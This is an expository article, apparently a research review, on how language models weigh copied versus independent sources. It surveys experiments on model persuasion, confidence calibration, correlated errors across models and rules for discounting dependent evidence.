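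Identical copies persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a forced choice between "True" and "False" hid most of the effect. In the forced choice, the rise in "True" answers from 64% to 76% could be chance. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure", the model answered "True" for 11% of the claims with one report, 59% with three identical copies and 100% with three different wordings.

The note about the wire story led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every claim, even true ones, partly because it had no way to express doubt. When "Unsure" was available, it chose that answer for every claim. It still gave the copies less credit than a single report with no note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim and not only as information about how to count the reports.

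Falsely telling the models that identical copies were independent had much less effect than falsely telling them that independent reports were copies. It did not significantly raise acceptance for any of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this makes a false claim of copying the more dangerous error, because it could lead the model to reject three real reports.

### Removing copies before a model learns from them

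A model that keeps learning from the news can retain claims from copied reports as lasting knowledge. Metales and colleagues simulated a month of this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student model. The model received reports of 400 true facts about invented people, 100 real changes to facts it had already learned, and 171 lies. Each lie came from one outlet, and ten others copied it verbatim. Each true claim had one to three independent origins.

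A second model, the judge, selected the claims the student should learn. In one version, the judge received all the reports, up to ten. In the other, it received only the earliest report from each group that the copy detector had linked.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted with all reports | Copied lies accepted with one report per group | Loss in true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 4.2 points |
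| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 1.2 points |

Removing copies reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because that model usually accepted a claim after a single report. With phi4 as the judge, the student learned 51% of the lies about invented people, down from 83%.

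Simple counting rules did much worse than a judge that saw one report per group. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two groups of reports rejected the half of the true claims that had a single origin, and still accepted 57% of the copied lies because the detector often missed a copy.

The detector in this simulation could not recognize paraphrases. In a later test, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and had the detector also compare names and figures, which catches most AI rewrites. With this change, phi4, acting as the judge, accepted 14% of reworded lies, down from 67%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Removing copies made practically no difference when two outlets told the same lie without copying each other.

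Removing the extra copies before the judge sees them works even if the judge ignores notes about sources. The method still depends on the detector that finds the copies, and these tests used invented claims that each had a clear origin.

### Recognizing shared evidence and using it

The participants in Yousif and colleagues' experiments knew which sources they had read but did not use that information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models for the same gap between knowing and using, with 500 invented scenarios. In one, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00. Later messages relay observations of where it was at another time, and the scenario explains which observation each message relays and how often each observer has been right before. The model must decide which cabinet the evidence favors at 14:00.

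The researchers asked models to identify the relevant facts in some conversations and to choose the better-supported answer in others. They then changed one fact at a time and measured how often the choice changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the observer with the better record 99.5% of the time, but it never changed its choice when two observers' records were swapped. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better observer every time and always changed its choice to match the swap.

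To test the effect of independence, Zhang and colleagues had the messages relay either separate observations or one shared observation. Across eight combinations of conditions, this difference changed choices by 70.2 percentage points in GPT-5.4, 55.0 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.7 in GPT-6 Sol.

The last figure does not show that GPT-6 Sol ignores copying. In the same eight conditions, the observers had been right either seven times in eight or four times in eight, and this difference changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. The model was already choosing one answer almost every time with good observers and the other almost every time with poor ones, so independence could change its choices by at most 5.7 points.

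In a second set of scenarios, the reports changed one step at a time. One speaker gave a message and then repeated it. Next, a second speaker passed on the same observation, and in the last step the second speaker reported a separate observation instead. The table shows how much each step changed the share of choices for one of the two answers.

| Model | Same speaker repeats the report | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
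|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |

GPT-6 Sol clearly responds to independence here. GPT-5.4 comes closest to ignoring copies while counting new evidence. The two steps that added only copies moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 27 points in total, as much as the separate observation did, so a model can respond strongly to independent evidence and still be moved by copies. GPT-6 Sol moved the opposite way when a speaker repeated a report, which resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction to the note about a wire story.

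The disputed scenarios have no single correct answer, and responding more strongly to independence is not always better. If an observer is very reliable, someone might reasonably reach the same conclusion from one observation as from two. The scenarios also state which observation each message relays, which real articles often leave out.

#### Telling models how to use the evidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to change this behavior in three Qwen models by adding text to the prompt. They compared the original prompt with four expanded versions, each with a different addition: the relevant facts restated in prose, the same facts as a list, the list followed by a rule, and irrelevant text about as long as the list. The rule was to consider each source's record and not to treat reports of the same evidence as independent confirmation.

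The table gives the change in choices when the second speaker had a separate observation instead of a shared one.

| Model | Original prompt | Irrelevant text | Facts in prose | Facts in a list | List and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0 | 30.0 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

Adding the rule to the list raised the effect of independence by about 19 to 22 points in all three models. Restating the facts in prose lowered the effect, even though the prose identified the reports that shared an observation. For Qwen3.6-27B, irrelevant text did nearly as much as the list and rule together, so part of the change may have little to do with the advice.

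The rule also made the two larger models much more responsive to the observers' past accuracy. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 25.2 points with the list alone to 64.4 with the rule. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the effect stayed below one point. All three models still answered correctly whenever a trusted record settled the question, so the additions had not damaged their ability to read the scenarios.

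#### Finding a flaw only when asked

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between recognizing and using information in an experiment on invented statistics rather than copying. In one scenario, an analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports a retention rate with a margin of error that would require millions. When the researchers asked six models to review this claim on its own, each found the specific flaw in at least 95% of its reviews.

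The researchers then placed the analyst's claim in a workplace conversation with three other sources and asked each model for its own estimate. The five models whose reasoning they could read questioned the impossible statistics in only 12% to 29% of their reasoning texts in this scenario. Even when the models did question them, they often relied on the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called the margin of error suspicious but still decided to give the analysis significant weight. Across the three subjects tested, adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

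Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it made the models more skeptical in general, because no model reduced its trust in the impossible statistics without also reducing its trust in valid ones. That conclusion is slightly too strong for some models. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also reacted more strongly to the impossible statistics than to the valid ones. The other three models did not benefit. Few users could write such a checklist, since it requires knowing the flaw in advance.

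A model might answer correctly when asked whether ten articles share a source, then count them as ten sources when writing a summary. Asking it that question would not reveal the error in the summary. To find it, a developer would have to change the sources while keeping the claims fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check whether the summary changes.

### What carries over to knowledge in the weights

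GPT-5.4 could ignore a second speaker because the scenario explained that both speakers were relaying the same observation. A model answering from its weights gets no such explanation, so a rule against double counting would help it little unless it also learns which claims share a source.

Repetition can make a claim more persuasive both in a prompt and in training, but only training changes the weights, so the size of one effect is weak evidence about the size of the other. In a learning experiment by Metales and colleagues, keeping a lie out mattered much more than reducing the number of times it appeared. A student that trained on a lie every time it appeared learned 86% of the lies about invented people, and one that accepted each lie only at its first report learned 83%. The student also reviewed accepted claims during later training, so even the second version had some repetition.

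A model's response to copies also depends on what it learned in training. With three copies in the prompt, phi4 accepted 90% of lies about invented people but only 24% of lies that contradicted facts it had learned. It also accepted only 20% of real changes after three copies. Prior knowledge therefore protects a model from copied errors in a prompt, but it can also prevent the model from correcting an error it learned from copies. If a model has learned from a thousand pages that the bridge opened in 1911, one archive record giving 1912 might not change its answer.

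The experiments with notes are more relevant to a developer who wants to label a domain as poorly sourced, because the model would probably read that label as text in its prompt. Some models might ignore the label, as phi4 ignored the note about the wire story, and others might treat it as evidence that the claims are false. But the researchers always put their notes beside reports, and a model answering from memory could react differently.

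Most of these experiments measured choices or token probabilities rather than stated confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) did ask models for their confidence, though it used older systems. On 200 science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 92.5% without any evidence and 98.6% with a good supporting passage. With a passage that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory, its confidence was 90.2%, although its accuracy rose from 73% to 88%. GPT-4o also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post or a private individual. It could therefore distinguish a strong source from a weak one when the text described the source. The thousand pages about the bridge lack that description, because they give the date without mentioning that the columnist was writing from memory.

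## Whether a model can sense thin support from the inside

A model that answers from its weights alone may lack support for a fact in two ways. The fact may be rare, meaning that the training data contains very little about it, as with an engineer's record that appears once in the corpus. A rare fact can still be well supported. Or the fact may be thin, meaning that the training data contains a great deal about it but all of it goes back to one source, as with the bridge.

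A sense of familiarity could help a model recognize rare facts, but it would probably mislead the model about facts with few independent sources, because copies also make an answer familiar.

### Rare facts

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that models could often estimate the probability that their own answers were true. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues reported that models answer a factual question more accurately when more training documents bear on it. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorts questions by whether the answer appears in the training data of a small open model. That model did better on questions whose answers it had seen in training, even when it was given the right document.

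In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested which errors can be detected from a model's internal activity. They had two open models complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", then blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the prediction a lot, the answer had depended on something the model had learned about the person; otherwise, it was more or less a guess.

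Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 wrong guesses and 1,406 wrong answers based on learned associations, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Existing detectors separated the guesses from correct answers well, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. For the association errors, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.69. A model trained to decline to answer learned to do so for 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the association errors.

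A perfect detector of guesses would therefore raise Llama's accuracy from 29% to 71% but leave all 1,406 errors of association in place. Those errors were also more common for well-known people and places, rising from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% of answers about the most popular.

Hardly any page says that Obama was born in Chicago, so these were not copied claims. A false date that a thousand pages state outright would probably look even more like ordinary recall.

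Rarity doesn't always produce doubt either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that models gave a probability of at least 95%. For obscure subjects, the right answer was missing from the model's top 100 candidates in over 34% of cases. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular the chosen option was, even though accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular options to 0.03 for the most popular.

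### Two studies that seem to conflict

A model's stated confidence can be a good guide to whether its answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, and later dropped one whose answer is disputed. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. Agreement with three extra samples separated them much less well, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.79.

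Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. One of these unanimous errors was about the origin of the ambulance, the sort of claim websites copy from each other, though Meyer and colleagues didn't trace the claim. With so few errors, all these figures are rough. Rewording the request for confidence also moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

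Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that self-reported confidence in four open models was usually higher for fabrications than for correct answers (AUC 0.28 to 0.36).

The two studies used different questions and different models. Every trivia question had an answer, while half of Mason and Anand's 200 questions had none, because they concerned invented people, fictional diseases or future events. A model that gets a trivia question wrong may half remember the right answer, which could lower its confidence. When a model makes up a detail about a fictional disease, its training contains no right answer that could have this effect. Mason and Anand's models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

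The inverted result needs some caution because the paper doesn't report what scale the models used to rate their confidence in their answers, or how the comparison treated replies that correctly declined to answer. The models' responses were right 75.8% of the time overall, so they must have handled at least half of the unanswerable questions properly. A model that confidently says a fictional disease doesn't exist is right to be confident. If the comparison grouped such replies with the fabrications, confidence would look more inverted than it was.

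Other work on smaller models is closer to Mason and Anand's view. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a 3-billion-parameter model's wrong answers with either the right answer or another plausible wrong one, and the model's stated confidence shifted by a similar amount in both cases. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) generally found no clear difference between confidence in right and wrong answers. The newer commercial models may be better at matching confidence to correctness. But none of these studies varied how many sources supported a fact, so even Meyer and colleagues' good overall scores could hide poor performance on facts with few sources.

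### Remembering copies and sources

To recognize from memory that a fact has thin support, a model would need some record of what it read. Even its record of how often it read something seems faint. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) compared two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose training text anyone can search. Nik Khah counted the exact copies of 747 sentences from six classic novels in each corpus, then checked whether the family trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it more easily.

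The effect was very weak among sentences from the same book, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters (−1 would be a perfect relationship). It was clear only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Famous lines are common in both corpora, so the test couldn't separate the effect of repetition from that of fame.

This doesn't contradict the finding that repetition changes a model's answers. Those experiments changed the share of pages that supported each of two rival answers. When every page about the bridge says 1911, the share is 100% whether there are fifty pages or five thousand, so the model's probability says little about the number of pages. It says nothing about the number of roots. (Nik Khah also measured predictions of exact sentences, and a model could conceivably report something that this measure misses.)

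Training also gives a model little chance to compare pages. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models treat unreliable sources, points out that models often don't see several documents together in training, let alone several on one subject. Two pages about the bridge may appear weeks apart in training, and the model can't look back at the first when it gets to the second.

Models have some memory for sources within a conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models pairs of words, with the second word supplied by either the user or the model, then asked who had supplied it. The models always recognized their own words when asked right after each pair. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they recognized 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

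*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model reports whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from its own knowledge. Swapping the document after the model had answered never changed the report. The researchers then copied in the internal state that another run had stored while processing the same question and answer with a different document. The report matched that run in every case they tested, across four models. So the report depends on a trace that the model leaves while answering. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a model's internal activity reveals whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge.

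That trace is part of the stored state of one conversation, and training leaves no similar trace. "Own knowledge" also groups the whole corpus into a single category. A model could correctly attribute 1911 to its own knowledge and have no record that a columnist was involved.

### Related facts as a clue

A fact might deserve less trust when the model knows little else related to it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They also scored facts by how often a model answered related questions correctly, using about eight per fact. Under pressure from simulated peers, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and 25.7 points on the 35% with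 the lowest.

The bridge's year might score badly, because if the thousand pages repeat only the year, the model may not know who built the bridge or what it replaced. But copies of a long article would repeat those details too, and an echo chamber supplies plenty of details that fit together. The score picks out isolated facts, which aren't necessarily copied, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it on copying. It also requires correct answers to the related questions, and in a field where sources rely on one another, those answers may come from the same copied pages.

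### When the answer key is circular

The same problem affects any test of calibration. Suppose a benchmark asks about 100 small-town bridges, and its writers looked up the answers on local history websites. The websites give the right year for 70 of the bridges. Two models learned from the same websites and always give the websites' year, but one states 100% confidence and the other 70%.

| Stated confidence | Scored with the websites' years | Scored with the town archives |
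|---|---|---|
| 100% | perfectly calibrated | 30 points overconfident |
| 70% | 30 points underconfident | perfectly calibrated |

The benchmark gives the perfect score to the wrong model. A developer who used it to train for calibration would make the second model more like the first. A third model that had somehow learned the archives' dates would have 30 correct answers marked wrong.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which one model, the judge, supplied the answer key for grading others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that this key overrated models less accurate than the judge, because it counted mistakes they shared with the judge as correct. This overrating was greater for models from the judge's own company or family. The key underrated models more accurate than the judge. A key that people compile from sources that copy one another should cause similar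 errors, but the size of the effect would depend on the field.

Checking a benchmark by hand may not reveal mistakes that the model and the answer key share. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer that their key marked wrong and found that seven were right. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model correctly answered eight. That procedure can't find shared mistakes, because the key marks them right. To find those, someone would have to check a sample of the answers marked right against a separate source, such as the archives.

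### Asking other models

A user who doubts one model's date for the bridge might ask several others. This helps with rare facts, since models that are guessing will often give different answers, but it helps much less with a mistake they all learned.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

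Newer studies find the same pattern in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the effective-number formula, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones if their correlation is 0.77, and to about 2.1 if it is 0.2.

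In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Three rounds of debate between models reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error practically unchanged.

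None of this proves that shared training text causes the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that similar text, the nature of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could all produce it. They flagged 5.5% of the questions because the key may list the wrong answer, and removing these made little difference. The size of the correlation matters more than its cause to someone deciding how much to trust an agreement.

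Choosing models that differ more helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models had in common. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086, which is still above chance.

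### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a model can rate how independent the sources in a field are. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* points out that earlier work on repetition, including the training experiments by Churina and colleagues, didn't separate copies from independent sources.

1. Invent two fields, such as the bridges of one imaginary country and the lighthouses of another. Give each structure a true opening year and one plausible wrong year.
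2. For each bridge, let one writer who is right 70% of the time give a year, and have 19 others paraphrase that writer. For each lighthouse, let 20 writers with the same reliability work independently.
3. Train a model on all these pages, mixed into ordinary text. Match the two fields for length and variety of wording.
4. With no documents in the prompt, ask the model for each year, its confidence and the number of independent sources behind the field.

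A model that only matches frequencies would be about 100% confident about the bridges and 70% confident about the lighthouses. The evidence justifies more confidence about the lighthouses (about 97% on average) than about the bridges (70%).

In this version, a model could succeed just by noticing that the lighthouse pages disagree. A second version should therefore make all the pages in both fields agree, so that the fields differ only in how their pages credit sources. The bridge pages would all credit one column, and each lighthouse page would name a different logbook. A third version would remove those credits. By Bara's argument, no reader could then tell the fields apart, so if the model's ratings still differed, the experimenters would know they had left in some other clue.

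Researchers could also try this on real facts. Olmo 3's training text is public, so they could trace a few hundred claims to their roots by hand, as Greenberg did for one, and ask the model to rate them. They would need to compare claims that appear on similar numbers of pages but have different numbers of roots. A model might do well by reasoning that small-town history usually comes from old newspapers. That would help users, but the model would be judging the kind of subject rather than remembering the corpus. That reasoning would miss a case like the muscle-disease literature, where hundreds of scientific papers rested largely on the work of one laboratory.

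## Rules for lowering confidence, and what they cost

Suppose a developer has grouped the pages about the bridge by root, or a model has ten articles in its prompt with a record of who copied whom. Someone still has to decide how far confidence should fall. There are at least five options:

- Count every report as independent.
- Count each root once.
- Scale the evidence down to the effective number of sources.
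- Average over the possible degrees of dependence, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
- Leave the number alone and tell the user in words that the support is thin.

All but the last produce a number of their own, so we can score them on problems with known answers.

### Two sources with three reports each

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a set of such problems in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In the bridge example, this would mean that two columnists independently remember a year, either 1911 or 1912, and three people copy the year from each columnist's manuscript. Copyists sometimes misread the bad handwriting and write the other year.

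Each report has a 65% chance of being right, but an error can come from the columnist or the copyist. Let *a* be the probability that a columnist remembers correctly and *e* the probability that a copyist writes the other year. A report is right if neither person errs or if both do, so *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = 0.65. The *dependence* is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same columnist.

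When all three reports from one columnist agree, their worth follows from a likelihood ratio. This is the calculation for a dependence of 0.3, where *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199:

1. The probability that all three reports are right is *a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³, or 0.387.
2. The probability that all three are wrong is (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³, or 0.135.
3. Three agreeing reports therefore multiply the odds by 0.387/0.135, or 2.87.
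4. One report alone multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.857. Since 1.857 to the power 1.702 is 2.87, the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones.

| Dependence | Columnist is right | Copyist errs | Three agreeing reports multiply the odds by | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 6.41 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 2.87 | 1.702 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 2.20 | 1.274 |
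| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.86 | 1.000 |

With a dependence of 0, the columnist never errs and the copyists make unrelated mistakes, so the reports are independent even though they share a source. With a dependence of 1, the reports are pure copies. In between, three matching reports make it fairly clear what the columnist remembered, but the columnist may have been wrong. At a dependence of 0.3, even a million matching reports from one columnist would be worth only 1.77 independent ones. The effective-number formula, which assumes bell-curve errors, gives a limit of 3.33.

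If a columnist's reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report at every dependence below 1.

### How the rules score

Shao and colleagues calculated the squared error of several rules relative to the exact answer, averaged over the possible sets of reports and over starting probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The last two rows of the table give the results of the same calculation for two more rules.

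| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority as one report | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Drop reports with identical wording | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
| Give every report a fifth of its weight | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |
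| Scale by the effective number, with the dependence known | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| Average over the four levels of dependence | 0.0060 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 | 0.0012 |

A squared error of 0.0447 corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. Suppose all six reports say 1911 and the two years started out equally likely. The right confidence is 97.6% if the reports are independent and 77.5% if each columnist's three reports are pure copies. Counting every report gives 97.6% in either case, while counting each source once gives 77.5%.

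A rule that counts each source once also has to settle how to combine that source's reports into one vote. When the reports are independent, using the majority does less than half as much harm as using the earliest. If three reports split two to one, the earliest is the odd one out a third of the time. Using the earliest also lets whoever publishes first decide that source's vote.

Dropping identically worded reports does badly at every level, since wording is a poor guide to where a report came from. The fixed discount is wrong even for pure copies, because it gives three agreeing reports a combined weight of 0.6, less than that of a single report.

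Scaling by the effective number works well, but it requires a correlation that is hard to measure outside an experiment. Even with the right correlation, it does slightly worse than counting each source's majority when the dependence is 0.6. It also shrinks the evidence from sources whose reports split two to one, even though that evidence needs no discount.

Averaging over levels of dependence doesn't require knowing the level in a particular case. The version in the table starts by treating the four levels as equally likely, and gives 82% when all six reports agree. If the four levels are equally common, no rule that works without the true level can have a lower average error. This version's average error is 0.0026, compared with 0.0063 for counting majorities and 0.0149 for counting every report. A reader who misjudges how common copying is would do worse.

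If a model mentions the copying but doesn't lower its stated confidence, it leaves the correction to the user. It might say that it is 98% sure of 1911 and add that all the reports come from two columns. The experiments by Yousif and colleagues suggest that many people wouldn't work out that 98% is too high. Mentioning the copying is more useful beside a corrected number, as a warning that new evidence could easily change it.

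### Which way a discount should move belief

Each rule multiplies the starting odds by 1.857 raised to some power, and a discount reduces that power. If every report says 1911, no discount can lower the probability of 1911 below its starting value. Ignoring exact copies leaves the probability at least as high as one report per root would make it.

Correctly discounting copied reports can also raise confidence in a claim. Suppose a photograph of a foundation stone makes 1911 90% likely, but all six reports from the two columnists then give the year as 1912. Counting every report lowers the probability of 1911 to 18%. If the reports are pure copies, counting each columnist only once raises that to 72%.

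*Split the Labor* (2026) proposes a discount of this kind for combining evidence from several sources. This discount also moves the combined estimate toward the starting probability, whether the evidence was for or against the claim. A model that rejects a claim because the reports behind it are copies, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, isn't following any of these rules.

*Split the Labor* also explains why the discount should apply within groups of related reports instead of to all reports equally. Suppose sixteen pages copy one column that gives 1911, and four independent historians give 1912. Each source is right 70% of the time. The average correlation across all pairs of pages is 0.63, so the effective-number formula gives 1.5 sources for the whole set. Scaling all twenty pages down equally to that total lowers confidence in 1911 but still leaves it ahead, with a probability of 69%. Discounting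 only the sixteen copies leaves one source for 1911 against four for 1912, and the probability of 1911 falls to 7%.

The paper presents its group discount as an untested approximation. It also depends on someone having grouped the sources correctly.

### Telling models to count each source once

Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 of these problems, with 744 at each level of dependence. The prompt stated the starting probability, the reliability of the reports, the level of dependence, which reports shared a source, and how the errors arose. This was enough information to calculate the exact answer.

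Each model received every problem in four forms. One was a plain list of reports, and another grouped the reports by source. A third added an instruction to use only each source's earliest original report. The fourth added a note that copies contain no new information and that the model should avoid over-counting and under-counting.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol didn't need the instruction. With the plain list, Opus stated probabilities within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but two problems, and Sol in all but one. When told to count each source once, both did so in every problem, and their answers got worse wherever that rule was wrong. The table shows how much the instruction improved (+) or worsened (−) squared error compared with the plain list.

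| Dependence | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.044 | −0.044 | −0.030 |
| 0.3 | about −0.023 | about −0.023 | −0.007 |
| 0.6 | about −0.012 | about −0.012 | +0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 |

The loss of 0.044 from the instruction is large for these problems, because it adds about a third to the error that even a perfect reasoner would make. When the reports are independent, that reasoner would have an average squared error of 0.133 against the truth, since six reports of this quality often leave real doubt.

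Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. When the reports were pure copies, it counted three of them as about 2.9 reports instead of one. The instruction corrected this and cut Haiku's squared error from 0.0312 to 0.0010. On independent reports, the same instruction made its answers less accurate, because Haiku's own answers were closer to the truth than the rule's.

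GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the starting probability. The rule gave a different probability in 415 of the problems with independent reports, and Luna matched it in only one of them. The instruction still improved Luna's answers on independent reports by 0.014. A developer who checked only whether models obeyed the instruction would have rated Opus and Sol highest and Luna lowest, but the instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least.

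Two open models gave similarly mixed results. The instruction worsened Gemma 3's squared error by 0.026 on independent reports and improved it by 0.043 on pure copies. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved at every level of copying.

The note about over-counting and under-counting was much safer. It never raised squared error by more than 0.0002 for any of the four commercial models at any level. But it helped Haiku little on pure copies, lowering squared error by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the instruction.

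#### Why a blanket instruction is risky

An instruction to count each source once corrects a model that treats copies as independent evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested already discounted exact repetitions strongly. The instruction may make such models discount them too much.

Following the instruction can also discard evidence. In an example from *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), someone buys two newspapers that based their stories on the same wire report. Counting the wire report once would ignore whatever each newspaper checked for itself.

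Shao and colleagues recommend testing the instruction on each model. A developer asks the model questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and compares the squared errors. For questions about small-town bridges, the known answers should come from archives, not copied websites. Their tests of all four commercial models cost only $99.45. The developer should repeat the comparison whenever the model or the rest of the prompt changes.

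These problems were easier than real ones because the prompt disclosed the dependence between sources. In a smaller follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words, using four ordered levels. Opus and Sol had both come within 0.001 of the exact answer in all 998 problems when given the numbers, but with only the words, Opus did so in 319 and Sol in 435. Opus still gave sensible weights, treating three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 when the right figure was 1.70.

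### Objections to discounting

Thousands of textbooks give the same correct value for the speed of light, though most of their authors copied it and never measured it. A rule that lowered confidence whenever documents copied one another would lower a model's confidence in some of the best-tested facts.

One solution is to count independent original sources instead of documents. If five independent measurements agree, and each is right 90% of the time, they justify odds of 59,049 to 1 between two rival values, however many textbooks repeat them. But a program that traces sources may not find those measurements, because textbooks often leave out the original experiments. If it finds no original sources, their number is unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume there is only one.

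Mistakes of this kind can cancel the benefit of a discount. Suppose well-tested claims deserve 99% confidence and thinly supported ones deserve 70%. Stating 70% for a well-tested claim and stating 99% for a thinly supported one are both off by 29 points, a squared error of 0.084. So lowering confidence in every claim in a domain from 99% to 70% helps only if more than half the claims are thinly supported. If exactly half are and the developer can't tell which, stating 84.5% for all of them halves the average squared error, from 0.042 to 0.021.

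People who reject a scientific finding often say that the scientists are only repeating one another. A model that lowered its confidence whenever someone said this would be easy to manipulate, because anyone can say it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that what a message claims about its source changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing in the conversation verifies the claim. A user might therefore lower a model's confidence in a hundred studies by claiming that they all came from one laboratory.

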